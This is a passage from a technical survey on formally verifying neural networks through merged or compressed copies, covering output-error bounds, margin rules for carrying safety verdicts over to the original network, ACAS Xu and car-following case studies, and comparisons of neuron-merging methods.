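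The error does grow this fast in some networks. Suppose every layer has two neurons that both compute ReLU(u + v), where u and v are the previous layer's values. If u and v are positive and both too high by 0.01, the next two values are too high by 0.02, and after ten layers the error is 10.24. Prabhakar's a, without the factor 2, is exactly 2 for this network. Any bound that uses only the layers' widths, largest weights and Lipschitz constants has to cover this case, so it cannot grow more slowly. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) derives bounds from these quantities for networks in which some neurons stop working or send wrong values, and proves that the bounds are tight.

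In other networks, the errors partly cancel from layer to layer. Suppose each layer computes

u′ = 0.6u + 0.8v, v′ = −0.8u + 0.6v

with biases that keep both ReLU neurons on. Each layer then rotates the error without making it longer. If u and v both start 0.01 too high, neither value is ever off by more than about 0.014. But n · w is 2 · 0.8 = 1.6, so the layer-by-layer bound reaches 1.1 after ten layers. It assumes that every layer receives the worst possible error for its own weights, while the layer before can't actually produce that error each time. To see this, a method has to look at the weights of several layers together.

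Small changes can also build up when no layer enlarges errors. In a chain of 100 layers that each multiply their input by 1, raising every weight by 1 percent multiplies the output by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) proves bounds of this product form for networks without activation functions, with one factor for the relative change in each layer's weights.

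Normalisation layers, which rescale neurons' values to keep them in a steady range, can make the growth worse. One type, batch normalisation, rescales each neuron's values across a batch of inputs. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that it can make a network's sensitivity to changes in its inputs or weights grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix lengthens a vector. The product of the weight matrices' norms is then at most 1, so a bound must also include the normalisation steps to capture the growth. The proof for inputs uses two almost identical batches that the rescaling gradually moves further apart. Trained networks often use fixed scaling factors instead of rescaling each batch, which makes batch normalisation an ordinary linear step.

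How far a merge can shift the output therefore depends heavily on which layer it is in. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) finds that a disturbance in one layer grows exponentially with the number of layers after it. In an experiment on an image classifier, adding noise to one layer's weights reduced accuracy most when that layer was close to the input.

In the network with 100 neurons per layer, the first layer contributes 8,000 of the 8,421 units in Prabhakar's bound, or 95 percent. An engineer could use a smaller tolerance in the early layers and a larger one in later layers. Under the repaired bound, the third hidden layer can have a tolerance 100 times larger than the first layer's and add about the same amount to the output error. This makes it easier to merge neurons near the output, but neurons in the first layer must still be almost exact duplicates to be merged.

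Some methods analyse the particular networks instead of using a general formula. Xiang and Shao (2022) compute the output error between two networks by reachability analysis. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) encloses the values of merged neurons in intervals, so that the reduced network's output range contains the original's.

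## What a verdict on the reduced network proves about the original

What a verdict on a reduced network proves about the original depends on e, a bound on the difference between each output of the original and the corresponding output of the reduced network, for every input in X. It doesn't matter whether the bound comes from δ and the weights or from a direct comparison of the two networks.

### Rules for carrying a verdict over

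Let f be the original network, g the reduced one and Y the set of safe outputs. Distance means the largest difference in any single output. There are three possible outcomes:

1. The original is safe if, for every x in X, all points within e of g(x) lie in Y. One of those points is f(x), so f(x) lies in Y.
2. The original is unsafe if, for some x in X, g(x) is more than e away from every point of Y. Since f(x) is within e of g(x), it can't be in Y.
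3. In all other cases, g does not settle the question.

For the property "the output never exceeds c", the first rule requires g to stay at or below c − e, and the second requires g to exceed c + e somewhere. An ordinary verifier can check both, because only the bound changes. If the property limits a weighted sum of outputs, the margin is e times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For 2y₁ − 3y₂, the margin is 5e, because y₁ can be too low by e while y₂ is too high by e. If rounding can also move the original's output by up to r, a proof about the software in use needs e + r in place of e.

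An engineer can get the same result by enlarging the unsafe region by e and leaving the outputs of g unchanged. Xiang and Shao (2022) apply the first rule this way in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*. They don't use the second rule, so they carry over only proofs of safety.

The second rule needs an actual input. An interval bound on the outputs of g proves safety if the bound, enlarged by e, stays inside Y. But a bound that lies only partly outside Y does not prove a violation, because g may never produce the outputs in that part.

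A full proof about the original network must therefore show that the reduced network has the property and that this result carries over to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes writing these two parts as separate proofs that an independent program can check. For delta-bisimulation, the second proof would have to show that e is a valid bound.

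### A false proof on the three-neuron network

For positive x, the earlier network N(x) = ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x) computes 3x, and its two reduced versions compute 2.8x and 3.2x. For inputs from 0 to 1, the output of each reduced version is within e = 0.2 of the original's, and the original's highest output is 3.0.

The claim "the output never exceeds 2.9" is false for the original. But 2.8x never exceeds 2.8, so a verifier would prove the claim for this reduced network, and an engineer who ignored e would wrongly conclude that it holds for the original. Allowing for e, the reduced output would have to stay at or below 2.7, which it doesn't. Ignoring e can also produce a false alarm. A reduced network that computes 3.2x violates the claim "the output never exceeds 3.1", although the original satisfies it.

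With the margin included, the two versions give these verdicts:

| Claim for inputs from 0 to 1 | Original | Verdict from 2.8x | Verdict from 3.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2.5 | false | refuted | refuted |
| at most 2.9 | false | undecided | refuted |
| at most 3.1 | true | proved | undecided |
| at most 3.5 | true | proved | proved |

Every "proved" or "refuted" in the table is correct, so an engineer can use whichever version gives an answer. Here the two versions together settle every limit, because 2.8x proves all limits from 3.0 upwards and 3.2x refutes all limits below 3.0. Two versions won't always settle every limit for other networks, but trying a second one only takes another run on a small network.

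Xiang and Shao (2023) use too small a margin in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*. They define ρ as the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on X, which makes it the smallest valid e. They then enlarge the reduced network's outputs by only ρ/2, and say that this follows directly from the definition. The three-neuron network is a counterexample. Its ρ is 0.2, so by their rule all outputs of the original would be at or below 2.8 + 0.1 = 2.9.

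They applied this rule to a network that controls a car's distance from the car ahead. Replacing five layers of 20 neurons with two layers of 5 cut the computing time from 12.4 seconds to 1.1. The value of ρ was 1.0234, so the margin should have been 1.0234 instead of about 0.51. In their plots, the region computed with the small network contains the one computed with the original, but their rule doesn't guarantee this.

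### Why the input set needs limits

The error of both reduced versions of N grows with x, so if x can be any positive number, no e is valid and neither rule applies to the whole set. An engineer therefore has to set limits on the inputs before using a reduced network of this kind. Pixel values have natural limits, and sensor readings usually do too.

The rules also decide fewer limits when the bound is valid but loose. With the layer-by-layer bound of 1.88 as the margin, checking 2.8x proves only limits of 4.68 or more and refutes only limits below 0.92, so every limit in the table would be undecided.

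Under Prabhakar's exact bisimulation, with no input or output neurons merged, e is 0 on every input. Both verdicts then carry over without a margin, and X doesn't need to be bounded. A case is undecided only if the verifier fails to reach an answer about the reduced network.

### Classifiers need a lead of more than 2e

To prove that the original classifier gives every input in X the same label, we must show that the reduced network's score for that label exceeds every other score by more than 2e on all of X. This margin is enough because the original's score for that label can be at most e lower, and any other score at most e higher. If another label's score is higher by more than 2e on some input in X, the original gives that input a different label.

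Suppose e is 0.5 and the reduced network gives "cat" 4.2 and "dog" 3.5. The original's scores could then be 3.7 and 4.0, which would change the label to "dog". If "cat" scored 4.6, the worst case would be 4.1 against 4.0, and the label would stay the same. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar test but gives each score its own error, so the required lead is the sum of the two errors.

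The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the two errors go in opposite directions. If merging raises both scores by 0.5, the lead doesn't change. An engineer can instead add to both networks an output neuron that computes "cat" minus "dog", and bound the error of that output directly. That error is never more than 2e and may be much less.

Many classifiers convert their scores into confidences that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that a class with confidence p of at least 1/2 leads every other class by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). Setting this lead equal to 2e gives the confidence above which both networks must choose the same class:

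p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2e))

For e = 0.5 this is about 73 percent, and for e = 2 it is about 98 percent.

At lower confidence, two networks can have very similar scores and still choose different classes. The top class's lead shrinks to zero at the border between two classes, so no positive e guarantees agreement there. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only where the original network is confident. They tested this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, comparing each original with a pruned copy. Their tool, VeryDiff, proved 77 such claims, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. This tracking helped prove agreement on confident inputs but slowed down proofs that the labels always match, where the original's lead can be arbitrarily small.

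### Why agreement on samples is not enough

Neither high test accuracy nor agreement between the two networks on test inputs provides a value for e. If two classifiers agree on 10,000 randomly drawn images, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03 percent of images drawn the same way, but there could still be a violation somewhere in X.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports several cases where perfect agreement on one set of inputs did not hold on new ones. Somani extracted circuits, which are parts of a language model that carry out one task, such as choosing the right closing bracket. One circuit was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new prompts. A circuit for closing quotation marks, selected using 768 prompts, failed on one of 512 new ones. In another test, a short program matched every example in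 the dataset, but a solver found a three-symbol input on which the program chose the wrong quotation mark.

Measuring the error itself on samples has the same weakness. Ashok and colleagues merge neurons that have similar values on sample images, and then apply the measured differences to a whole region around an image. A small network shows how this can go wrong:

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(2x − 1), y = p + q

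If the only sample is x = 1, both neurons have the value 1 and the measured difference is zero. Merging them gives 2 · ReLU(x), which never exceeds 3.0 for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The original reaches 3.5, so using e = 0 would produce a false proof that its output is at most 3.2.

### What to do with an undecided case

If the verifier returns an input on which the reduced network comes too close to the limit, the engineer can run the original on that input. This takes very little computation and doesn't require e. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search of this kind, which looks for a violation in a pruned network and then checks it on the original.

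If the original violates the property on the input the verifier returns, the property is false for the original. If it doesn't, other inputs may still violate it. Suppose an engineer uses 2.8x to check that the original's output is at most 2.9, so the verifier looks for reduced outputs above 2.7. It might return x = 0.965, where 2.8x is 2.702. The original gives 2.895 there, which is within the limit, but it gives 3.0 at x = 1, which is not. It is therefore better to have the verifier find the input with the highest reduced output, which here is x = 1.

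When such tests find no violation, a smaller δ may help, because it usually lowers e, though it leaves a larger network. How small e has to be depends on how close the original comes to the limit. Let M be the original's highest output on X and c the limit. The rules always settle the question if e is less than half the distance between M and c:

- If M is below c, the reduced output is at most M + e. Adding the margin gives at most M + 2e, which is below c.
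- If M is above c, the reduced output is at least M − e on the input where the original reaches M. This is above c + e.

For a classifier, the same reasoning shows that a proof will carry over if the original's lead is always more than 4e. For 3.2x and "at most 3.1", M is 3.0, so any e below 0.05 is enough. But no neurons in N can merge with δ below 0.2, so reducing δ below that would just give back the original.

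Splitting X can help in such a case. For inputs from 0 to 0.91, the error of 3.2x is at most 0.182 and its output is at most 2.912. These add up to 3.094, which proves "at most 3.1" for that range. The verifier then only has to check the original on inputs from 0.91 to 1.

Knowing the direction of the error can also help. On inputs from 0 to 1, 3.2x is never below the original, so any upper limit that holds for 3.2x also holds for the original. This proves that the original is at most 3.3, which the rule with e = 0.2 leaves undecided. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build reduced networks whose single output is always at least as high as the original's. A violation in the reduced network may not occur in the original, so they check it there. If it doesn't occur, they split some of the merged neurons, preferably ones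 whose splitting rules out the false counterexample, and verify again.

A reduction saves time only if enough proofs carry over to the original network, because the verifier has to check the remaining cases on the original. Ashok and colleagues tested this on 200 images with a handwritten-digit classifier that had six hidden layers of 300 neurons. Verifying the original took 48 minutes and proved robustness for 197 images. After they removed 14.7 percent of the neurons, the whole process took 36 minutes and 195 proofs carried over. With 18.1 percent removed, only 63 carried over. With 19.4 percent removed, the verifier still proved the reduced network robust for 196 images in 34 minutes, but the error was so large that none of these proofs carried over.

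## Collision-avoidance networks checked through compressed copies

Xiang and Shao accept any compressed copy of a network, whether made by merging neurons or trained from scratch, and find e by comparing the outputs of the whole copy with those of the whole original. In 2022 they tried this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Checking a safety property took about 170 times less computing time on the copies than on the originals, but most of this gain disappears once the undecided cases are counted.

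### Approximate bisimulation as a relation between outputs

Xiang and Shao call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs are at most ε apart for every input in X. Their ε is therefore an output error like e, not a tolerance on weights like δ. The definition doesn't use groups or pre-sums. The two networks must have the same input and output dimensions, but they can have different depths and unrelated weights.

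The name comes from the approximate bisimulation of Girard and Pappas, which requires related states to remain related after every step. Xiang and Shao keep a matching condition of this kind, but that condition adds nothing for a feedforward network, which gives one output for each input and then stops.

Two of the paper's formulas need correcting. Definition 5 takes the error between two networks to be the supremum of all precisions with which they are approximately bisimilar. This is always infinite, because networks that are approximately bisimilar with one precision are also approximately bisimilar with every larger one. The error should be the infimum, the smallest valid precision. The other formula, for the distance between outputs, compares every output of one network with every output of the other, even when the inputs differ. By that formula, a network that computes 3x for inputs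 from 0 to 1 would be at distance 3 from itself. The paper's calculations correctly use the largest difference between the two networks' outputs for the same input.

### Subtracting one network from the other

To find this largest difference, Xiang and Shao combine the two networks into a joint network:

1. The first layer contains the first-layer neurons of both networks, which all read the same input.
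2. In the following layers the networks run side by side, with no weights between them.
3. If the copy has fewer layers, extra layers pass its last hidden values on unchanged until the original has caught up.
4. After both output layers, a final layer subtracts the copy's outputs from the original's.

A reachability tool then computes the reachable set of the joint network on X, and e is the size of the largest output in that set. If the set is made up of polyhedra, the tool only has to check their corners, because the largest output occurs at one of them.

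For positive x, the earlier three-neuron network N outputs 3x and its reduced version outputs 2.8x. Their joint network has five hidden neurons and outputs the difference, 3x − 2.8x = 0.2x. For inputs from 0 to 1, its reachable set is the interval from 0 to 0.2, so the true error is e = 0.2. The bound computed from the weights was 1.88.

Xiang and Shao first tested the method on a randomly generated network with one input, one output and five hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a copy with two layers of 10 neurons on the original's inputs and outputs, and the joint network gave e = 26.1. They plot the outputs on a scale from −900 to −300, so e is about 4 percent of the range shown. The test provides little evidence about networks in use, which have trained weights and usually many inputs.

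### Twenty-seven ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu system uses 45 networks, whose weights take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Each network has five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. Xiang and Shao checked property φ3 on 27 of these networks. The property requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

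Each copy had two hidden layers of 10 neurons, so 20 hidden neurons replaced 300. They enlarged the unsafe region by e and checked whether the copy's outputs could reach it. They also verified all 27 originals directly, which makes it possible to see what the undecided cases really were:

| Result from the copy | Networks | e | Time on the originals | Time on the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proved safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s | 7.2 s |
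| undecided, in fact safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4.2 s |
| undecided, in fact unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s | 1.7 s |
| all | 27 | 0.0013 to 0.1838 | 2,238 s | 13.1 s |

Every safe network with e of 0.0254 or less was proved safe through its copy, and every safe network with e of 0.0369 or more stayed undecided. Xiang and Shao also attribute the undecided cases mainly to e being too large.

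That explanation doesn't fit the three unsafe networks, whose copies are very accurate. They stayed undecided because the method carries over only proofs of safety. Applying the margin rule to violations as well, or running the originals on suspicious inputs, might have settled these three cases with almost no extra computation.

### How much time the copies saved

Xiang and Shao's table shows that using the copies reduced total verification time by about 19 percent, from 2,238 seconds to 1,805. This is a modest saving, although they conclude that the reduction was significant. Checking the 27 copies took 13 seconds, and verifying the nine undecided originals directly took another 1,792.

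The saving is small because the five originals that took longest to verify, at 151 to 504 seconds each, all stayed undecided when checked through their copies. One possible reason is that an original that behaves in a complicated way on X takes longer to analyse, and a copy with 20 neurons probably can't approximate it as closely.

Xiang and Shao report results for only one size of copy, and a larger one might have saved more time. The copies took half a second each on average, against 83 seconds for the originals, so copies that took ten times as long would still have been much faster than the originals. If larger copies had brought e below about 0.03 for the six safe networks, those cases might have been settled as well.

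The 19 percent also leaves out the time spent computing e. The paper defines its two columns of times as verification times for the original and compressed networks, and gives no separate time for the joint network. The copies' times are too short to include the joint network's. One original took 463 seconds to verify and its copy took 0.19 seconds, although the joint network for that pair contains all 300 neurons of the original. The table also leaves out the time spent training the copies.

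Computing the 27 values of e would cancel the saving if it took 433 seconds in total, an average of 16 seconds each. If computing each e took as long as verifying the original network, the whole procedure would take about 4,040 seconds, 81 percent longer than verifying the originals directly.

### When computing e can pay off

The joint network for an ACAS Xu pair has 320 ReLU neurons, 20 more than the original. An exact analysis of the joint network must cover every combination of active neurons that the original can reach on X, so it takes at least as long as an exact analysis of the original. Deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given e of each other is coNP-complete, as Teuber and colleagues note, so in the worst case it is as hard as ordinary verification.

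Xiang and Shao describe their e as an overestimate of the true difference, so they may have used a faster approximate analysis of the joint network. In that case, the same analysis might have proved φ3 directly for some of the original networks, but they don't report a comparison with direct verification.

Computing e makes more sense if many properties share it. Suppose computing it takes as long as verifying the original once, which is 2,238 seconds across the 27 networks, and later properties turn out like φ3, with the undecided cases again accounting for 80 percent of the original time. Each property then saves 433 seconds across the networks, so the method saves time overall from the sixth property onward. If the copies settled every case, it would save time from the second.

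All these properties must concern inputs in the set X used to compute e. The ACAS Xu properties mostly cover different flight situations, so an e computed for φ3's inputs is of little use for the others. An X large enough to cover them all takes longer to analyse and usually gives a larger e.

An exact analysis of the joint network also makes the copy less useful. Just before the subtraction, the tool has the original's exact reachable set, which it could store and use to check any later property of the outputs on X without running either network. The copy is worthwhile only if the stored set has too many pieces to be practical, or if later checks involve input sets not known in advance, as happens in control loops.

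### Tracking the difference between similar networks

The approximate methods that take the least computation give loose bounds on a joint network. For N and 2.8x with inputs from 0 to 1, interval propagation gives 0 to 3 for the original and 0 to 2.8 for the copy. Because it treats the two outputs as unrelated, it bounds their difference only between −2.8 and 3, which gives e = 3 instead of 0.2. Splitting the input range into 100 equal pieces lowers e to 0.228. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so splitting each range into 100 pieces would produce ten billion boxes.

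VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, avoids much of this problem because it bounds the difference itself at every layer. As in the bound computed from δ, the difference before the activation function comes from inherited error, weight differences and bias differences, but VeryDiff uses each neuron's own numbers instead of the largest in the layer.

The ReLU step depends on whether each neuron of a pair is always on, always off or unstable on X, which gives nine combinations. If both neurons are always on, for example, the difference passes through unchanged. Teuber and colleagues add a further overestimate in only three of the nine, such as when both neurons are unstable. When proving that two networks stay within a given e, VeryDiff was typically more than 10 times faster than other methods in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times faster in the ninth.

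This approach needs networks with similar weights, so that each neuron of one has a counterpart in the other. Copies that someone trains from scratch with two layers instead of six have no such counterparts. Networks reduced by delta-bisimulation do, because merging keeps the layers and each merged neuron stands for known members of the original. To compare N with 2.8x, for instance, we can write the merged neuron out twice:

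Original: ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x)

Reduced: ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(1.2x)

Only the middle pair differs, by 0.2x, so the bound on the output difference is 0.2 for inputs from 0 to 1, without splitting the range.

*SimCert* (2026) also tracks the difference between an original and a compressed network, but it certifies their similarity only with a stated probability, because worst-case methods greatly overestimate the range of possible outputs. A probabilistic certificate does not provide an e that holds for every input in X, so it can't support a sound proof.

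### When the copy goes into service

People often want to use the compressed network itself, for example on a small device. The bound e also works in this direction, so if the original is safe with a margin of e, the copy is safe.

In *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023) apply the joint network to quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits. They generated a random network with one input and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, then cut off every weight and bias after the fourth decimal place. No weight changed by more than 0.0001, but the output could change by up to 0.5008 for inputs from 0 to 1. They call this change very small compared with the range of the outputs.

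In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) use the measured differences to retrain a compressed network. Their handwritten-digit classifier had 218,058 parameters and labelled 98 percent of test images correctly. Quantization cut its size from 855 to 226 kilobytes, but accuracy fell to 91 percent. They computed how far each score could differ between the two networks around ten chosen images, moved the training targets partway towards the original's scores, and retrained. The average difference in scores fell from about 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy returned to 98 percent.

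Mo and colleagues don't compare this with ordinary retraining for the same number of rounds, so it's unclear how much the measured differences helped. The guaranteed differences apply only to the regions around the ten images. Mo and colleagues also warn that the number of pieces in the exact reachable set may grow exponentially.

Another way to check a copy is to reuse the original's proof. When a verifier rules out a combination of active and inactive neurons, often only a few of them cause the contradiction. *MUC-G4* (2025) stores these small sets and tests whether they also lead to contradictions in the compressed network. This worked better for quantized networks than for pruned ones, because quantization mostly leaves the same neurons active. The method needs a finished proof for the original, so it doesn't help if the original was too large to verify.

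### Reusing e in a control loop

A network that controls a machine repeatedly reads the machine's state and gives a command. A verifier has to analyse the network again at every step, each time for a new set of states, so one value of e can save time at hundreds of steps.

Xiang and Shao did this with the car-following network in their 2023 paper. In their scenario, the lead car brakes hard and the network gives a new acceleration command every 0.01 seconds for three seconds, which makes 300 steps. At each step, the method does the following:

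1. It computes all the measurements that the network could receive.
2. It finds the reachable set of the small copy for those measurements.
3. It enlarges this set by a margin that covers the difference from the original network.
4. It computes every position and speed that the cars could reach under any of these commands.

If the margin is at least e, the enlarged set contains every command the original network could give. The states computed at the end of the step then include every state the original could lead to, and the same argument applies to the next step. The paper's margin of e/2 is too small to guarantee this.

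Using the copy saved 11.3 seconds of computing time, not counting the time needed to compute e, which Xiang and Shao describe as a one-time computation done beforehand. For this scenario alone, the method saves time overall only if computing e takes less than 11.3 seconds, but the same e can be reused for other starting speeds and distances.

The engineer has to choose X before knowing which states the cars will reach, so X must be large enough to contain all the possible measurements. A program should check this at each step, but the published algorithm does not.

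### Comparing two controllers over many steps

Engineers often retrain a controller when new data arrive and want to keep their existing safety proof. Habeeb's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, treats this as a problem of comparing the old network with the new one. If the old system always stays at least a certain distance from every unsafe state, the new system is safe as long as it never strays that far from the old one.

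A bound on the difference for equal inputs isn't enough for this, as Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, point out. Both systems start in the same state, but their first commands may differ slightly. From then on they are in different states, so the two networks receive different inputs. Habeeb and colleagues therefore call two controllers K₁ and K₂ (L, ε)-conformant if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂ in X,

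‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. When the inputs are equal, ε is simply an output error. If e bounds the difference for equal inputs in this measure, and one of the controllers has Lipschitz constant L, the two are (L, e)-conformant.

Suppose the machine's next state is A · x + B · u, where x is its current state, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. If the two systems are D apart before a step, they are at most h · D + c apart after it, with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ · L and c = ‖B‖ · ε. Starting from the same state, after k steps they are at most

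c · (1 − hᵏ) / (1 − h)

apart. If h is below 1, this never exceeds c / (1 − h). If h is above 1, it grows exponentially with the number of steps, much as the earlier bounds grew with the number of layers.

Habeeb and colleagues calculated the bound for two versions of a simulated rocket landing, with L = 1 and ε = 2. In the version with h = 1.101, the bound is 3.20 after 10 steps and about 30,000 after 100. The second figure is useless because the rocket starts only 60 units above the ground. In the version with h = 0.901, the bound is 1.31 after 10 steps and never exceeds about 2.02. The simulated systems always stayed closer together than the bound allowed.

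The bound is loose partly because it assumes that feedback always increases a deviation, although a good controller reduces it. For example, suppose a machine's next state is x + u, and the two controllers are u = −0.5x and u = −0.5x + 0.1. Each step halves the existing deviation and adds 0.1, so the two systems are never more than 0.2 apart. But h is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the formula gives a bound of 11.3 after 10 steps.

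To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues build a joint network with a separate input for each controller, which doubles the number of input dimensions. The network outputs the distance between the inputs and the distance between the commands, and a verifier checks whether the command distance can reach L times the input distance plus ε. ReLU neurons can compute these distances exactly, because |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). On eight pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 100 hidden neurons each, every check took less than a second. For the rocket controllers, the verifier usually found violations within seconds, but proofs of conformance took longer, and the time grew with network size.

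*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a planning controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, with a faster neural network that imitates it. The controller's safety and stability guarantees carry over to the network as long as the network's error stays within an allowed limit, here 3. In simulations from 100 random starting states, every error stayed below the limit and the system never violated its constraints.

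## Image classifiers: how much can be merged before accuracy falls

Two groups have merged neurons in trained image classifiers and measured how many test images the smaller networks still labelled correctly. Chau and colleagues wrote the first implementation of delta-bisimulation and compared it with two methods that use neurons' values on sample images. Boldi and colleagues tested their approximate M-fibrations. Both groups could remove many neurons before accuracy fell much, but neither bounded the output error e.

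### Three rules for removing neurons

Chau and colleagues used fully connected classifiers for three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They write 3×100 for a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The three methods differ in how they choose and replace neurons:

- Their version of delta-bisimulation compares incoming weights and biases. The distance between two neurons is the largest difference in any one weight or in the bias. A clustering program joins neurons that are close together, and a randomly chosen member represents each group.
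- DeepAbstract, the method of Ashok and colleagues, clusters neurons with similar values on sample images and keeps one neuron from each cluster.
- LiNNA, the method that Chau and colleagues propose, also uses values on sample images. It replaces each removed neuron with a linear combination of the neurons that it keeps in the same layer.

To see what the linear combination adds, suppose three neurons have these values on three images:

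a = (1, 0, 2), b = (0, 1, 1), c = (2, 1, 5)

c's values are not close to those of a or b, so merging c with either would cause an error. But c equals 2a + b on all three images. If a, b and c feed a neuron in the next layer with weights 1, 1 and 3, LiNNA can delete c and change the weights on a and b to 1 + 3 · 2 = 7 and 1 + 3 · 1 = 4. On the third image, that neuron receives 18 both before and after the change.

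With many images, an exact combination rarely exists, so LiNNA chooses the coefficients that give the smallest total squared difference. It has two ways of choosing which neurons to keep. The greedy version tries removing each remaining neuron in every layer, makes the removal that causes the smallest error, and repeats. The fast version keeps the neurons whose values vary most from image to image.

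### Comparing single weights instead of pre-sums

Prabhakar's definition compares the pre-sums that neurons receive from each group, while the implementation by Chau and colleagues compares weights one by one. The two rules agree as long as no neurons merge in the previous layer. Once h₁ and h₂ have merged, they can disagree in either direction:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + 3h₂), g₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + 2h₂), g₃ = ReLU(1.2h₁ + 3.2h₂)

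Both g₁ and g₂ have a pre-sum of 4 from the group {h₁, h₂}, so Prabhakar's definition lets them merge with δ = 0. Their single weights differ by 1, so the implementation merges them only if δ is at least 1. The single weights of g₁ and g₃ differ by 0.2, so the implementation can merge them with δ = 0.2, but Prabhakar's definition requires δ = 0.4 because their pre-sums are 4 and 4.4.

The second case affects the error bound because individual weights that each differ by δ can add up to a pre-sum difference of 50δ if 50 neurons have merged in the previous layer. The one-layer bound given earlier still holds if p, the number of groups in the previous layer, is replaced by n, the number of neurons in that layer, and if every two members of a group are within δ of each other. Some clustering methods don't ensure the second condition, because they join two groups as soon as one member of each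 is close enough. Chau and colleagues don't say which kind of method they used.

Their experiments therefore test a close variant of Prabhakar's method. A program that compared pre-sums would form different groups, and the merged network's accuracy could be higher or lower.

### Accuracy and running time

On MNIST and FashionMNIST networks of size 3×100, greedy LiNNA was the most accurate method, followed by fast LiNNA, DeepAbstract and bisimulation. On the FashionMNIST network, bisimulation's accuracy was already dropping rapidly with 40 percent of the neurons removed, while LiNNA's stayed stable up to about 60 percent.

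On CIFAR-10, Chau and colleagues compared bisimulation only with fast LiNNA, which was always more accurate. Some bisimulation results are missing because the researchers struggled to find suitable values of δ. Users of bisimulation choose δ and then find out how many neurons remain, while LiNNA lets them choose the number directly.

LiNNA and bisimulation both worked better on wider networks. On MNIST networks with four hidden layers of at least 400 neurons each, LiNNA could remove 80 percent of the neurons and bisimulation 55 percent without a significant loss of accuracy. Chau and colleagues don't say how large a loss they count as significant. They attribute the redundancy to the common practice of training networks larger than the task requires.

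As layers were added, LiNNA's accuracy rose slightly, while bisimulation's fell slightly and varied a lot from network to network.

The median times for reducing MNIST networks, in seconds, were:

| Method | 3×100 | 7×100 | 4×400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | 1.1 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| LiNNA, fast | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| LiNNA, greedy | 56 | 230 | not tested |
| DeepAbstract | 187 | 2,419 | not tested |

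Bisimulation was the fastest method on networks with 100 neurons per layer, but fast LiNNA overtook it on wider ones. One likely reason is that bisimulation compares neurons in pairs. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and a layer of 400 has 79,800. The measured times cover only the reduction, since Chau and colleagues did not verify any properties.

Another approach is to remove too many neurons and then restore some. On a 5×100 MNIST network, restoring the neurons whose values differed most from their replacements gave a more accurate network than reducing it directly to the same size. A more thorough method tries restoring each removed neuron in turn and keeps the one that helps most. In networks reduced by half, it typically had to restore only one or two neurons to correct the label of one image. It took about 4 seconds per image, compared with less than 1 second for the simpler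 method, and produced less accurate networks overall.

### Similar weights and similar values

Two neurons can have similar values on every image in a collection even though their weights are very different. Many pixels at the edges of MNIST images are always black. Let x₂ be the brightness of such a pixel in

p = ReLU(x₁ + 5x₂), q = ReLU(x₁ − 5x₂)

Since x₂ is 0 in every image, p and q have the same value on those images, and DeepAbstract or LiNNA can merge them without losing accuracy. A rule based on weights keeps them separate because their weights from x₂ differ by 10. But a robustness property also covers images in which the edge pixel is slightly brighter. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, p is 1.5 and q is 0.5, so merging them causes an error on an image that the property covers.

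Small weight differences can also add up. Suppose each of a neuron's 784 incoming weights is 0.01 higher than the corresponding weight of another neuron. The two neurons are within δ = 0.01 of each other, but on an image with 100 fully bright pixels and the rest black, their weighted sums differ by 1. A rule that compares the neurons' values on sample images would detect this difference if the sample included such images.

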